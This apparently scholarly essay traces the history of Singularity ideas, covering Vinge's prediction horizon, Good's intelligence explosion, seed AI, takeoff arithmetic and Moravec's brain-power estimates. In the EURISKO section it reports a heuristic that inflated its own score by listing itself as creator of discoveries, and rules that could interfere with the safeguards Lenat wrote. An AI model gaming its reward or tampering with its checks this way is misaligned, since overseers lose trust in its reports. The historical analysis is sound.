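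Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and that groups of humans understand and manage things no single member could. He saw a gradually thickening fog ahead rather than a sharp barrier. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking beyond a certain point, and that some of Vinge's fans scolded others for trying. He named nobody, but he might have had "Staring" in mind, which calls such attempts futile.

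Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a creature whose conscious decisions looked much like a human's but drew on far more unconscious work, so that from outside it would seem to have extraordinary intuition.

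On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some more years, and it would bring progress that is qualitatively less understandable than before. He said that this left the shape of the posthuman world entirely open, and that he liked people to speculate about it. He thought the most likely outcome was a very rapid takeoff spread across many small systems, and the next most likely was no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson conceded, replying "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about when and how fast were not part of the concept.

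Hanson's complaint was fair, since hardly anyone on the list would have disputed Vinge's weaker claim. But in weakening it, Vinge also dropped the part Hanson had objected to most, that events after the Singularity cannot be predicted.

Michael Lorrey, another member, suggested that the Singularity was really a horizon that moved away as one approached it. People who became smarter would see further, would still regard themselves as human, and would never reach it. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became greater than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person is there before and after. An embryo becomes a child, and the child in some sense includes the embryo, yet nobody would say that the embryo had merely extended its horizon. What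 is unknowable therefore depends on the observer. The limit on prediction applies to people who stay as they are and implies little about those who change.

Damien Sullivan argued that the superhuman already existed, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and a company's chief executive makes decisions that rest on more thinking than one brain could do. He expected that linking minds directly would transform individual lives and make such organisations more efficient, but would not create anything superhuman of a new kind. He allowed that if the Singularity only means that novelists cannot imagine what comes next, people dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities would qualify, even if an economist saw only a modest rise in output.

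Damien Broderick had published *The Spike*, a book on the Singularity, the year before, but the posts Hanson selected include only a joke about geeks from him. His considered view was close to Vinge's milder one, that the Singularity is a barrier to confident prediction but people should still think hard about it.

Yudkowsky's most useful contribution was to separate speed from unknowability. He asked his opponents whether they would accept that in a million years, or a billion, the world would look to us as if it had gone through a Singularity, "Just in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". Anyone who said yes was granting that a Singularity was possible and only hoping that it would happen at a comfortable pace. He thought that feedback between intelligence and technology would make it happen faster than they hoped. A yes supports his case less than he wanted, because people cannot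 foresee the world a million years from now in any case, so the answer does not show that smarter minds are what would make it unknowable.

On the same day he posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each thinker sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge the mathematician finds it self-referential "and thus unknowable", Hanson the economist finds it rapid but knowable, and Yudkowsky, who calls himself a cognitive engineer, exalts intelligence above everything. The parody ends with the line "And they are still debating". Two days later Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled all the questions by flipping a coin, and could confirm that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

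### Goals for a mind that nobody can predict

Bostrom had raised the most serious difficulty with the prediction horizon. Calling the aftermath of the Singularity unpredictable means that we cannot know what it will be like, which is a much stronger claim than that we know little about it now. Someone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good Singularity rather than a bad one, or to design an AI's goals, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

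In 1996 Yudkowsky came close to accepting this limit on prediction, so he proposed to hurry and let the Powers decide what was worth doing. He still thought this way in September 1998, when he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. But he was never consistent. In the December 1996 message that defends the incomprehensibility of Powers, he also maintained that they would be ethical, which is the most important prediction to make about them. Two years later he said that his new dream had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", and such wishful thinking is easy when nothing can be known about the future.

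In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky adopted a better rule, that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity must be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI. People who predict that posthumans will still compete or trade are usually relying on habits that evolution gave to humans, and a mind built from scratch need not have them. The rule still permits forecasts that start from how the mind in question works. He published his own "educated guesses" about the aftermath that same year.

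The rule suggests a way around Bostrom's difficulty that Bostrom had also found. A superintelligence with advanced technology would rearrange the world to suit its values, so people who can influence those values know something important about the outcome, even if they cannot picture it. Beyond the prediction horizon, a smarter mind's aim is much easier to predict than its moves. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could predict that it would try to win, but they could not have predicted its moves unless they were as good at chess themselves.

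Two difficulties remain. A goal such as benefiting humans lacks the exact definition that winning has in chess, so it might come to mean something unintended in circumstances that no programmer had imagined. A seed AI can also rewrite itself, and so could change its goals in a way that Deep Blue could not. Anyone who says its goals will survive the rewriting is predicting something about a mind far beyond our own. If Friendly AI is possible, at least one such prediction has to be reliable, and the limit on prediction cannot be as complete as Yudkowsky had claimed in 1996.

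Yudkowsky still accepted Vinge's limit on prediction in 2001. In a message to the list that summer, a few weeks after the launch of *Creating Friendly AI*, he defined the Singularity as the arrival of minds smarter than ours, together with "the breakdown of our predictions" that this brings. The book ends on a "core of unknowability", which is a much weaker claim than "utter incomprehensibility". The weaker claim removes the contradiction between limited prediction and designing goals, because a designer can settle what a mind aims at and leave open what it will do. It does not answer the engineering question of whether the aim would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

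Vinge had taken a similar position in his 1993 essay. He expected old models to fail, but wrote that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and could make things happen in less hostile ways. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small nudge matters enormously and it may not be clear which nudge is right. Yudkowsky knew the essay by 1998, so this passage at least probably influenced him, though he did not credit it. He first took from Vinge the idea that nobody can see past the Singularity, and by 2001 he was working on which nudge was right, a question Vinge had left open.

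## Self-improving machines before seed AI

The question of whether an AI's goals can survive many rounds of self-improvement assumes an AI that can improve itself. By the time Yudkowsky began to design one, mathematicians and programmers had been discussing such machines for about fifty years, and Douglas Lenat had built a program that rewrote its own rules. Their accounts differ on how capable a machine must be before one improvement leads to the next, and on what it improves.

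### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how living things could have grown more complicated through reproduction. A machine that builds another must contain both the plans and the tools, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than its parent. The timeline in *AI Risk Opportunity* reproduces his 1948 answer, that machines below a certain minimum complexity can produce only simpler machines, while those at the minimum can copy themselves or even build something more complicated. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he added that above this critical size the process can become "explosive", with each machine building others more capable than itself.

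Yudkowsky's Transcend Point of 1998 is a similar threshold, below which improvement fizzles out and above which it sustains itself. But von Neumann's threshold is one of complexity, and his machines need not be intelligent. Nothing connects Yudkowsky's idea to von Neumann's lectures, so they are a precedent rather than a source. A talk that Alan Turing gave in 1951 is also a precedent. Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. He thought they would do so by learning and by talking to one another to sharpen their wits, but he did not suggest that they would design better machines.

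I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, suggested in 1959 that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. He already thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes his better-known 1965 version, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

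Part of Good's argument is true by definition, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. It does not follow that the machine can design something better than itself, or that later improvements will keep coming at the same size and speed. Each could be half as large as the one before, or take twice as long to find. Good did not address these possibilities, and most of the later debate about the intelligence explosion has been about them.

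Good's argument starts with a machine already far beyond the cleverest human and doesn't explain how to build it. The largest difference in Yudkowsky's idea is that a seed AI starts below human level and is supposed to reach that point by improving itself.

Good is graded as a probable debt because Vinge's 1993 essay quotes his passage. Yudkowsky presented his own feedback argument in 1998 as a reply to More and did not mention Good. By 2007 he was crediting Good by name, dividing Singularity thinking into three schools and attributing the intelligence explosion to Good and the limit on prediction to Vinge. LessWrong's article on the Singularity summarises this division. He may well have credited Good earlier, and a message or footnote doing so from before mid-2001 would turn the probable debt into a stated one.

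### Solomonoff and Schmidhuber

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name, modeled the intelligence explosion mathematically in a 1985 paper, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. In his model, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Once machines can do the scientists' work, each year's spending on machines adds members to the community. The larger community makes computing cheaper faster, so the next year's spending adds even more members. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point", though real growth would have to run into some limit first.

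Two years later Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, wrote a thesis on programs that learn how to learn. He proposed a population of programs that compete and change, as in evolution. The programs that do the changing also compete and change, so the system learns its own learning method. Schmidhuber specified what the machines would alter, which Solomonoff had left open in his model of how fast research would go, but he did not forecast an explosion.

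Both works are precedents, but Yudkowsky mentions neither man where he explains self-improvement. As a self-taught teenager, he was unlikely to come across either work, since one appeared in a management journal and the other was a German student's thesis.

### EURISKO

Yudkowsky's debt to Lenat differs in that he named Lenat constantly. Lenat's first program of this sort was AM, the Automated Mathematician. According to LessWrong, AM used hundreds of handwritten heuristics, or rules of thumb, to modify small pieces of Lisp code in search of interesting concepts. AM did fairly well for a while, but its heuristics never changed, and they became less useful as its concepts moved away from the ones Lenat had written them for. In EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976 and developed into the early 1980s, heuristics were themselves concepts that other heuristics could modify.

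The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes the program's work on Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. EURISKO stored each concept as a record with named slots. The Worth slot for the weapon Energy Gun began at 500 and eventually fell to 100, while the values for weapons that proved more valuable rose towards the maximum of 1,000. The My Creator slot recorded where a concept had come from. At first this was always Lenat, but as the runs went on, more of these slots held the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept. Lenat wrote that the changes to the fleets were random at first. Then patterns appeared, such as that more ships were better and that smaller ships were better, and EURISKO turned these lessons into new heuristics.

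Lenat entered EURISKO's fleet in the 1981 United States championship and won. Many of its 96 ships were stationary and lightly armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules extensively, and he won again the next year. EURISKO also produced new designs in VLSI, the design of chips with very large numbers of transistors. Yudkowsky considered a program promising if it did at least one thing no human had done, and he thought both results met that standard.

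It is hard to say how much of this was the program's work. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller victory and gave EURISKO 40. Nobody could check this because he did not release the code, which turned up in the Stanford AI Laboratory archives after his death in 2023.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why programs like AM and EURISKO stopped making progress. AM had done well partly because a simple mathematical function takes only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to those lines often yields another meaningful function. A heuristic is longer and less regular, and a small change to it usually produces nonsense. Lenat concluded that the program needed far more knowledge of the world. According to LessWrong, he originally started his next project, a huge database of common sense called Cyc, to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. In 1998 Yudkowsky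 instead attributed the failure to EURISKO's inability to program new domains for itself. A person had to write the basic concepts of ship design before it could start on ships. The two explanations are compatible, but Lenat's led him to collect knowledge by hand for decades, while Yudkowsky's led him to the idea of a program that understands programming.

Lenat reported another difficulty in his 1983 paper on the program. One of the heuristics that EURISKO invented soon reached nearly the highest possible Worth, and at first he could not see why. The heuristic looked for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators. EURISKO rewarded heuristics for what they had helped to create, so the rule's score kept rising even though it discovered nothing. Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to stop, because the rules had access to the code and could interfere with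 any safeguard he wrote. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify.

This weakens the answer Yudkowsky gave Emlyn O'Regan in 1999, that varied problems had kept EURISKO from going round in circles. The program had plenty of problems, yet one rule still gained more by altering the record of success than by succeeding. A seed AI could not use Lenat's cure either, at least not in the form he used, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to understand all of its own code.

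EURISKO may be the oldest source for seed AI. In December 1999 Yudkowsky wrote, in a message headed *EURISKO article obtained*, that he had been looking for one of Lenat's papers since he was about fourteen. If he remembered correctly, the search began in 1993 or 1994, at least two years before he read page 47 of *True Names*, so he was interested in self-improving programs before he was interested in the Singularity. Until that December he had known EURISKO only from secondhand accounts, and he wanted the paper to find out whether they had left out any fundamental concepts. He therefore wrote the 1998 draft of CaTAI without having read it, knowing only the general idea, some examples and that the program had worked up to a point. He still acknowledged a large debt to EURISKO, which he called the record holder in seed AI since 1982 in the same message.

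### What Yudkowsky meant by seed AI

The term "seed AI" dates from at least 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as an alternative title for CaTAI. In November 1999 he told the Extropians list that he had invented it. Another member, Rob Harris, replied that he had seen it some eight months earlier on a philosophy list and had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers. Yudkowsky answered that he had published it before then, and that the artificial-life people might have reinvented it with another meaning. The 1998 title is about six months older than the thread Harris remembered, which supports Yudkowsky's claim but doesn't rule out an earlier use elsewhere.

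Harris also asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" its own source code, as the definition required. Yudkowsky referred him to a section of CaTAI on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing, which he summarises in *The Plan to Singularity*. The four abilities apply to source code roughly as follows. A program represents code if its data structures mirror the code's parts. It notices if it can mark simple facts about those parts, such as that one step always follows another. It understands if it can connect those facts to goals and identify what a piece of code is for. It invents if it can start from a goal and write code that achieves it. An ordinary optimising program has the first two abilities at most.

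Yudkowsky thought people were badly equipped for programming. The brain has a visual cortex that recognizes objects without effort but nothing comparable for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex", and for this reason he expected a mind that was mediocre in other respects to be very good at improving itself.

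*Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, Yudkowsky's 2000 announcement of the second version, treats seed AI as a special problem within the larger one of building a general intelligence. LessWrong's later *Seed AI* credits him with the term but puts more weight on independence, defining a seed AI as one that rewrites itself over many rounds "without human intervention". In *The Plan to Singularity*, by contrast, thousands of programmers spend years building the parts, and a research team then explains to the AI every level of its own design, including the reasoning behind it, so that the AI can take over the work.

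By his own account, Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", but the first example already existed. He added two requirements that EURISKO did not meet. A seed AI had to understand its whole program, including its architecture, whereas EURISKO modified rules inside a framework that Lenat had built. It also had to be able to keep improving itself past the human level.

### The self-optimising compiler

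An optimising compiler is a simple example of a program that can improve itself, but only once. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the result faster. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they can run it on its own source code. The new compiler runs faster, but it applies the same optimisations as before, so its output is the same and running it on itself again gains nothing. In the terms Yudkowsky used with More, compiling itself raises the compiler's efficiency without raising the intelligence that finds further efficiencies.

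The "self-optimizing compiler" in *The Plan to Singularity* is more ambitious. It understands the logic of a program well enough to translate it between any two languages, even from raw machine code back into commented source. An AI with this ability could read and improve every part of itself. Yudkowsky credited the idea to Dan Clemmensen, but the credit does not show when he first read Clemmensen or whether he had seen Clemmensen's 1996 document on the Singularity. Yudkowsky recorded that he saw a path from a new programming language to such a compiler, and from the compiler to the Singularity, in the early hours of 28 April 1999. This convinced him to write the plan.

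Yudkowsky did not expect the compiler to be enough. He thought AIs that could rewrite their own code would probably end up with a superbly optimised version of their existing design, with some new tricks. They would not produce a new design with a new purpose, because that needs a spark of creativity that rewriting does not supply. He had a similar doubt about another stage of the plan, a worldwide pool in which AIs would exchange the heuristics they had learned. He wondered whether all the easy gains would come in the first two days, "after which nothing interesting will happen". EURISKO had followed much the same pattern, though over years.

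### The case for a hard takeoff

If self-improvement usually stalls, Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that a seed AI would not stall permanently. His reason, as he had told More, was that the main obstacle comes early, before the AI understands its own architecture. Until then, it can only speed up the parts it has, and EURISKO had got stuck at that stage. In 1998 he admitted that he was guessing when he called this the last obstacle.

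The argument is weakest at the human level, where More had expected AIs to stop. Yudkowsky replied that a human-level AI would already be ahead of humans, and illustrated this by imagining the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue. Such a player could wonder where to put his queen and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. With closer integration he would simply see the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead. An AI that combined a programmer's judgement with that speed, and perceived code directly, would write better code than the people who made it.

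In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky also argued that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, and that programming ability should therefore rise steeply around the human level. Neanderthals had no computers, so nobody knows how well they would have programmed. The comparison suggests at most that a modest change in brains can matter a great deal.

In Yudkowsky's account, an AI would first grow by improving its code, because in the short term it is limited to the hardware it is running on. He reserved the name "Singularity Point" for the stage at which the AI can also produce more computing power, by designing circuits or inventing molecular nanotechnology. From then on, better code and more computing power would both feed its growth. He thought that a superhuman AI with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesiser would need about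 two days to develop full nanotechnology, with a minimum of a few hours and a maximum of two weeks, but added that he was not an expert and could be completely wrong. He did not calculate how long the rise in intelligence itself would take.

Hanson later pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as someone who had tried something similar with people. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century in detail, long before others did, and led a skilled team for years. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive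 even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for the next round. Engelbart could improve his team's tools but not their brains. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't refute Hanson's explanation, because an AI that can alter its own mind may also need thousands of small insights to do it well. Engelbart's plan, like von Neumann's lectures, is a precedent for seed AI.

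### The arithmetic of "Staring into the Singularity"

The simplest argument for a fast rise is about hardware and is older than any of these. Yudkowsky (2001) opens *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* by asking what happens when computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs do the research. At least the premise goes back to 1996. On the day Yudkowsky announced the essay, Eugene Leitl objected on the Extropians list to his sentence "Computer power doubles every two years." Leitl thought progress came in jumps. He expected one from the spread of parallel machines, after which chip-making would reach its limits and further progress would have to wait for nanotechnology. He also complained that memory was hardly getting faster.

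Suppose that Yudkowsky's premise is right and that the AIs reach human ability. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years the speed would be infinite, so the trend must break down before then. The passage shows that steady progress by humans does not imply steady progress by machines. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky recommended the opening question as a quick way to startle an audience.

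The calculation takes for granted that each doubling needs the same amount of work as the last. If every doubling needs *r* times as much work, the successive times are 2, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)² and so on. For *r* below 2 they add up to

2 / (1 − *r*/2) years.

With *r* = 1 this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and with *r* = 1.5 it gives eight. At *r* = 2 the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no finite limit. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

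| Work for each doubling, relative to the last (*r*) | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Limit for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 16.1 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 20 years | none |
| 2.5 | 66.5 years | none |

The outcome depends on a number that the essay's opening does not mention, and on any delay that thinking cannot shorten. If six months of every original two-year doubling go to building factories and testing chips, and those six months never shrink, ten doublings take about eight years, and after that the speed doubles every six months indefinitely. That is very fast exponential growth, but the speed would never become infinite. The example quantifies More's objection about waiting for experiments.

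Solomonoff had made the same assumption eleven years earlier. In his model, a community of fixed size doubles the power of computers in a fixed time, which is the case *r* = 1, and growth also becomes infinite at a finite date. The chief difference is that Solomonoff's researchers multiply because people buy more machines every year, while Yudkowsky's run faster. Solomonoff's version therefore depends on spending, and it is precise enough for a reader to change an assumption and see what follows. In 1998 Yudkowsky allowed that the reaction might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above the human one.

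Evidence from chess suggests that returns can fall steeply, and a post on CITP Blog, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses it against Good's argument. For more than thirty years, the computing power behind chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, yet the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. A gain of 100 points means that the newer program should beat the older one 64 per cent of the time. Equal gains in rating therefore needed ever larger increases in inputs. This is a difficulty for anyone who expects more computing power to bring proportionally more intelligence, but it does not settle the value of *r*, because nobody knows how many Elo points, or their equivalent in research, it takes to double the speed of research.

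By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not come late. Fermi could work out beforehand that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind.

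## Moravec on computing power and machine successors

The calculation based on doubling speeds starts with an AI that already matches a human. In the 1990s, people often estimated when such an AI would arrive by comparing the power of computers with that of the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been making such comparisons since the 1970s. His book *Mind Children* (1988) also described a way to move a person's mind into a machine, and welcomed machines as humanity's successors. Yudkowsky wrote about all three subjects.

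### From the retina to a date

In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a computer to see in stereo, but the machine was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating that the brain performs about a trillion (10¹²) switching operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do.

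For *Mind Children* he compared the two at a point where both were well understood. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, does much the same job as the first steps of a robot vision program. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

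1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is multiplying by 100,000. In 1988 he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the counts he gave in 1998, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000. Scaling by that factor would give 10¹², his original figure.

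Moravec estimated when a given kind of machine would match the brain's computing power by extrapolating the historical fall in the price of computing.

| Forecast made | Brain's power (operations per second) | When a machine would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | In about 20 years, as a supercomputer |
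| 1988 | 10¹³ | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The last two dates are close together, even though the estimate had risen tenfold and the price had dropped tenfold, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

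In that paper Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played chess about equally well, so the estimate holds if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody had measured it. An estimate a thousand times higher would pass the same check if Kasparov could apply only one part in 30,000 of his brainpower.

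The estimate also assumes very efficient software. It is based on about 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that people might be unable to write such programs without building a whole brain first, in which case the reduction in computing power would come only after human-level AI.

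Moravec held that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, but he thought they would appear later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with brains of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the date he gave for cheap hardware.

### The brain estimate in Yudkowsky's texts

Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times higher than Moravec's, and he reached it differently. In the glossary of CFAI, he counts 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing 200 times a second, and gives the total as around 10¹⁷ operations a second. The product is actually 2 × 10¹⁶, which he rounded up by a factor of five. He had already mentioned both the synapse count and the firing rate in 1998, in "Singularity Analysis".

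Yudkowsky seems to have already had a brain of about that size in mind in "Singularity Analysis", where he guessed that an AI needing only a tenth of the brain's power might run on a single supercomputer in twenty years. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 performed a few trillion operations a second. If their speed doubled every eighteen months to two years, they would reach a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹³, in about three years, and a tenth of Yudkowsky's, between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, in 14 to 23 years. Yudkowsky may have been speaking loosely, but twenty years fits his own estimate and not Moravec's.

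The date in "Staring into the Singularity" is harder to trace. In the version that circulated by 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that computing speeds would match the raw processing power of the brain in 2021, but he didn't give his estimate of that power or the computer he started from. The date is consistent with either Moravec's 1988 figure of 10¹³ or Yudkowsky's figure of 10¹⁷. If speeds double every eighteen months, a 100-MIPS workstation of 1996 would reach the first figure in 2021, and the fastest supercomputer of 1998 would reach the second in the same year.

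Yudkowsky could easily have come across Moravec's number, since Moravec published the 1998 paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, but Yudkowsky evidently preferred to count synapses. Both choices were reasonable. A later review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treated estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second as plausible, while warning that the science was far from settled. The top of that range is about thirteen doublings above the bottom, or some 27 years at two years per doubling, so any date read off the trend depends on which estimate is used.

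### Computing power and the ability of researchers

Yudkowsky chose 2010 as his target in *The Plan to Singularity* because he thought AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, rather than basing the date on the brain's computing power. He agreed with Moravec that the founders of AI had worked on computers that were far too weak, and thought this explained why they had favoured theories that promised success with so little. But he also thought that a seed AI would need a great deal of original design, and that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough.

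In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky offered an alternative to the usual picture, in which AI arrives when rising computing power crosses a fixed line, the power of the human brain. He imagined a falling line, representing the intelligence needed to build an AI, above a row of peaks representing the best current projects. AI arrives when the line falls far enough to touch the highest peak.

In symbols, let *C*(*t*) be the computing power available at time *t*, *B* the power of the brain, *R*(*C*) the intelligence that researchers need when they have computing power *C*, and *S*(*t*) the intelligence of the ablest project. The usual picture puts AI at the time when

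*C*(*t*) = *B*,

and Yudkowsky's at the time when

*R*(*C*(*t*)) = *S*(*t*).

A brilliant team could succeed with less computing power than a brain has, and a mediocre one might need far more. Nobody knows the function *R*, so this picture can't be used to predict a date. He wrote in March 2001 that a single chip did about a billion operations a second and that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need.

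Yudkowsky used the growth in computing power to argue about safety. He thought more hardware lowers the intelligence needed to build an AI, but saw no reason why it should lower the intelligence needed to work out how to make one Friendly. In 2001, he thought building an AI was still harder than working out how to make it Friendly. Anyone who could build one on a Pentium III would be vastly smarter than he was and would, he hoped, know far more about Friendly AI. Later, with better hardware, any good hacker might be able to build one. On a machine with a thousand times the power of a brain, or a global network with a million times, somebody might create an AI by accident.

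Abundant hardware would also give careless projects an advantage. With enough computing power, evolving programs by trial and selection works as well as designing them and is faster. Yudkowsky thought an evolved AI would be harder to make Friendly, and he expected that work to take up most of the programmers' time, so a project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He wrote that in those conditions humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after AI first became computationally feasible, and that slowing AI research while computers kept improving would make things worse.

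Moravec treated more computing power as good news, whereas Yudkowsky argued that it makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier to achieve. But extra years of thought might make a theory of Friendliness easier to find even if faster computers do not. Yudkowsky's case against delay therefore holds only if the difficulty of building AI falls faster than understanding of Friendliness grows, and he had no measure of either.

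### The Moravec Transfer

The clearest trace of Moravec in Yudkowsky's work is the name "Moravec Transfer" for gradual uploading. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull and scans the outermost layer of the brain. A computer simulates that layer, and the patient can switch between the simulation and the living tissue to compare them. Once the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer.

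Yudkowsky's version in CFAI uses microscopic robots instead of the surgeon and replaces one neuron at a time. He suggested that if a robot can't predict a neuron's outputs perfectly, its error should be about a tenth as large as the variation caused by random heat. He added that the simulation would presumably also need to include hormones and other chemical and electrical effects. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that neurons do something no ordinary computer can. Yudkowsky wrote that if they were right, the robots and the new hardware would have to do it too.

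Yudkowsky credits Moravec with the idea through the name, but this does not show that he had read *Mind Children*, which is missing from CFAI's reference list. He may well have learned of the procedure from Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*, which covers Moravec's ideas. The microscopic robots come from Drexler's nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also differed from Moravec on when uploading would arrive and what role it would have. In 1999 he expected it twenty years after transhuman AI, so he saw it mainly as something a superintelligence could offer people.

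### Machines as heirs

Moravec expected intelligent machines to displace biological humans, and he was at peace with it. He thought of them as the children of human minds, who would inherit our culture but not our genes. He believed we should give them every advantage, as we would other children, and eventually make way for them.

In a passage of *Mind Children* reproduced in *AI Risk Opportunity*, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that even machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He still thought we had "very little choice" about building them. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth or the sun will expand. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture copes better with such dangers, and larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough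 has some chance of surviving forever.

The last step is correct as mathematics. Suppose the chance of a fatal disaster is 10 per cent in every century. A culture then has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and about half a per cent of lasting fifty, and it is certain to die eventually. If growth halves the risk each century, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent. Lasting forever is possible only if the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If the risk in successive centuries is 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total grows without limit and the culture is still certain to die.

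Moravec could leave the danger from the machines themselves out of his calculation because he counted a civilisation of machines as the survival of our culture. For anyone who wants people to survive, the machines are another early risk, which may be greater than all the asteroids and viruses combined.

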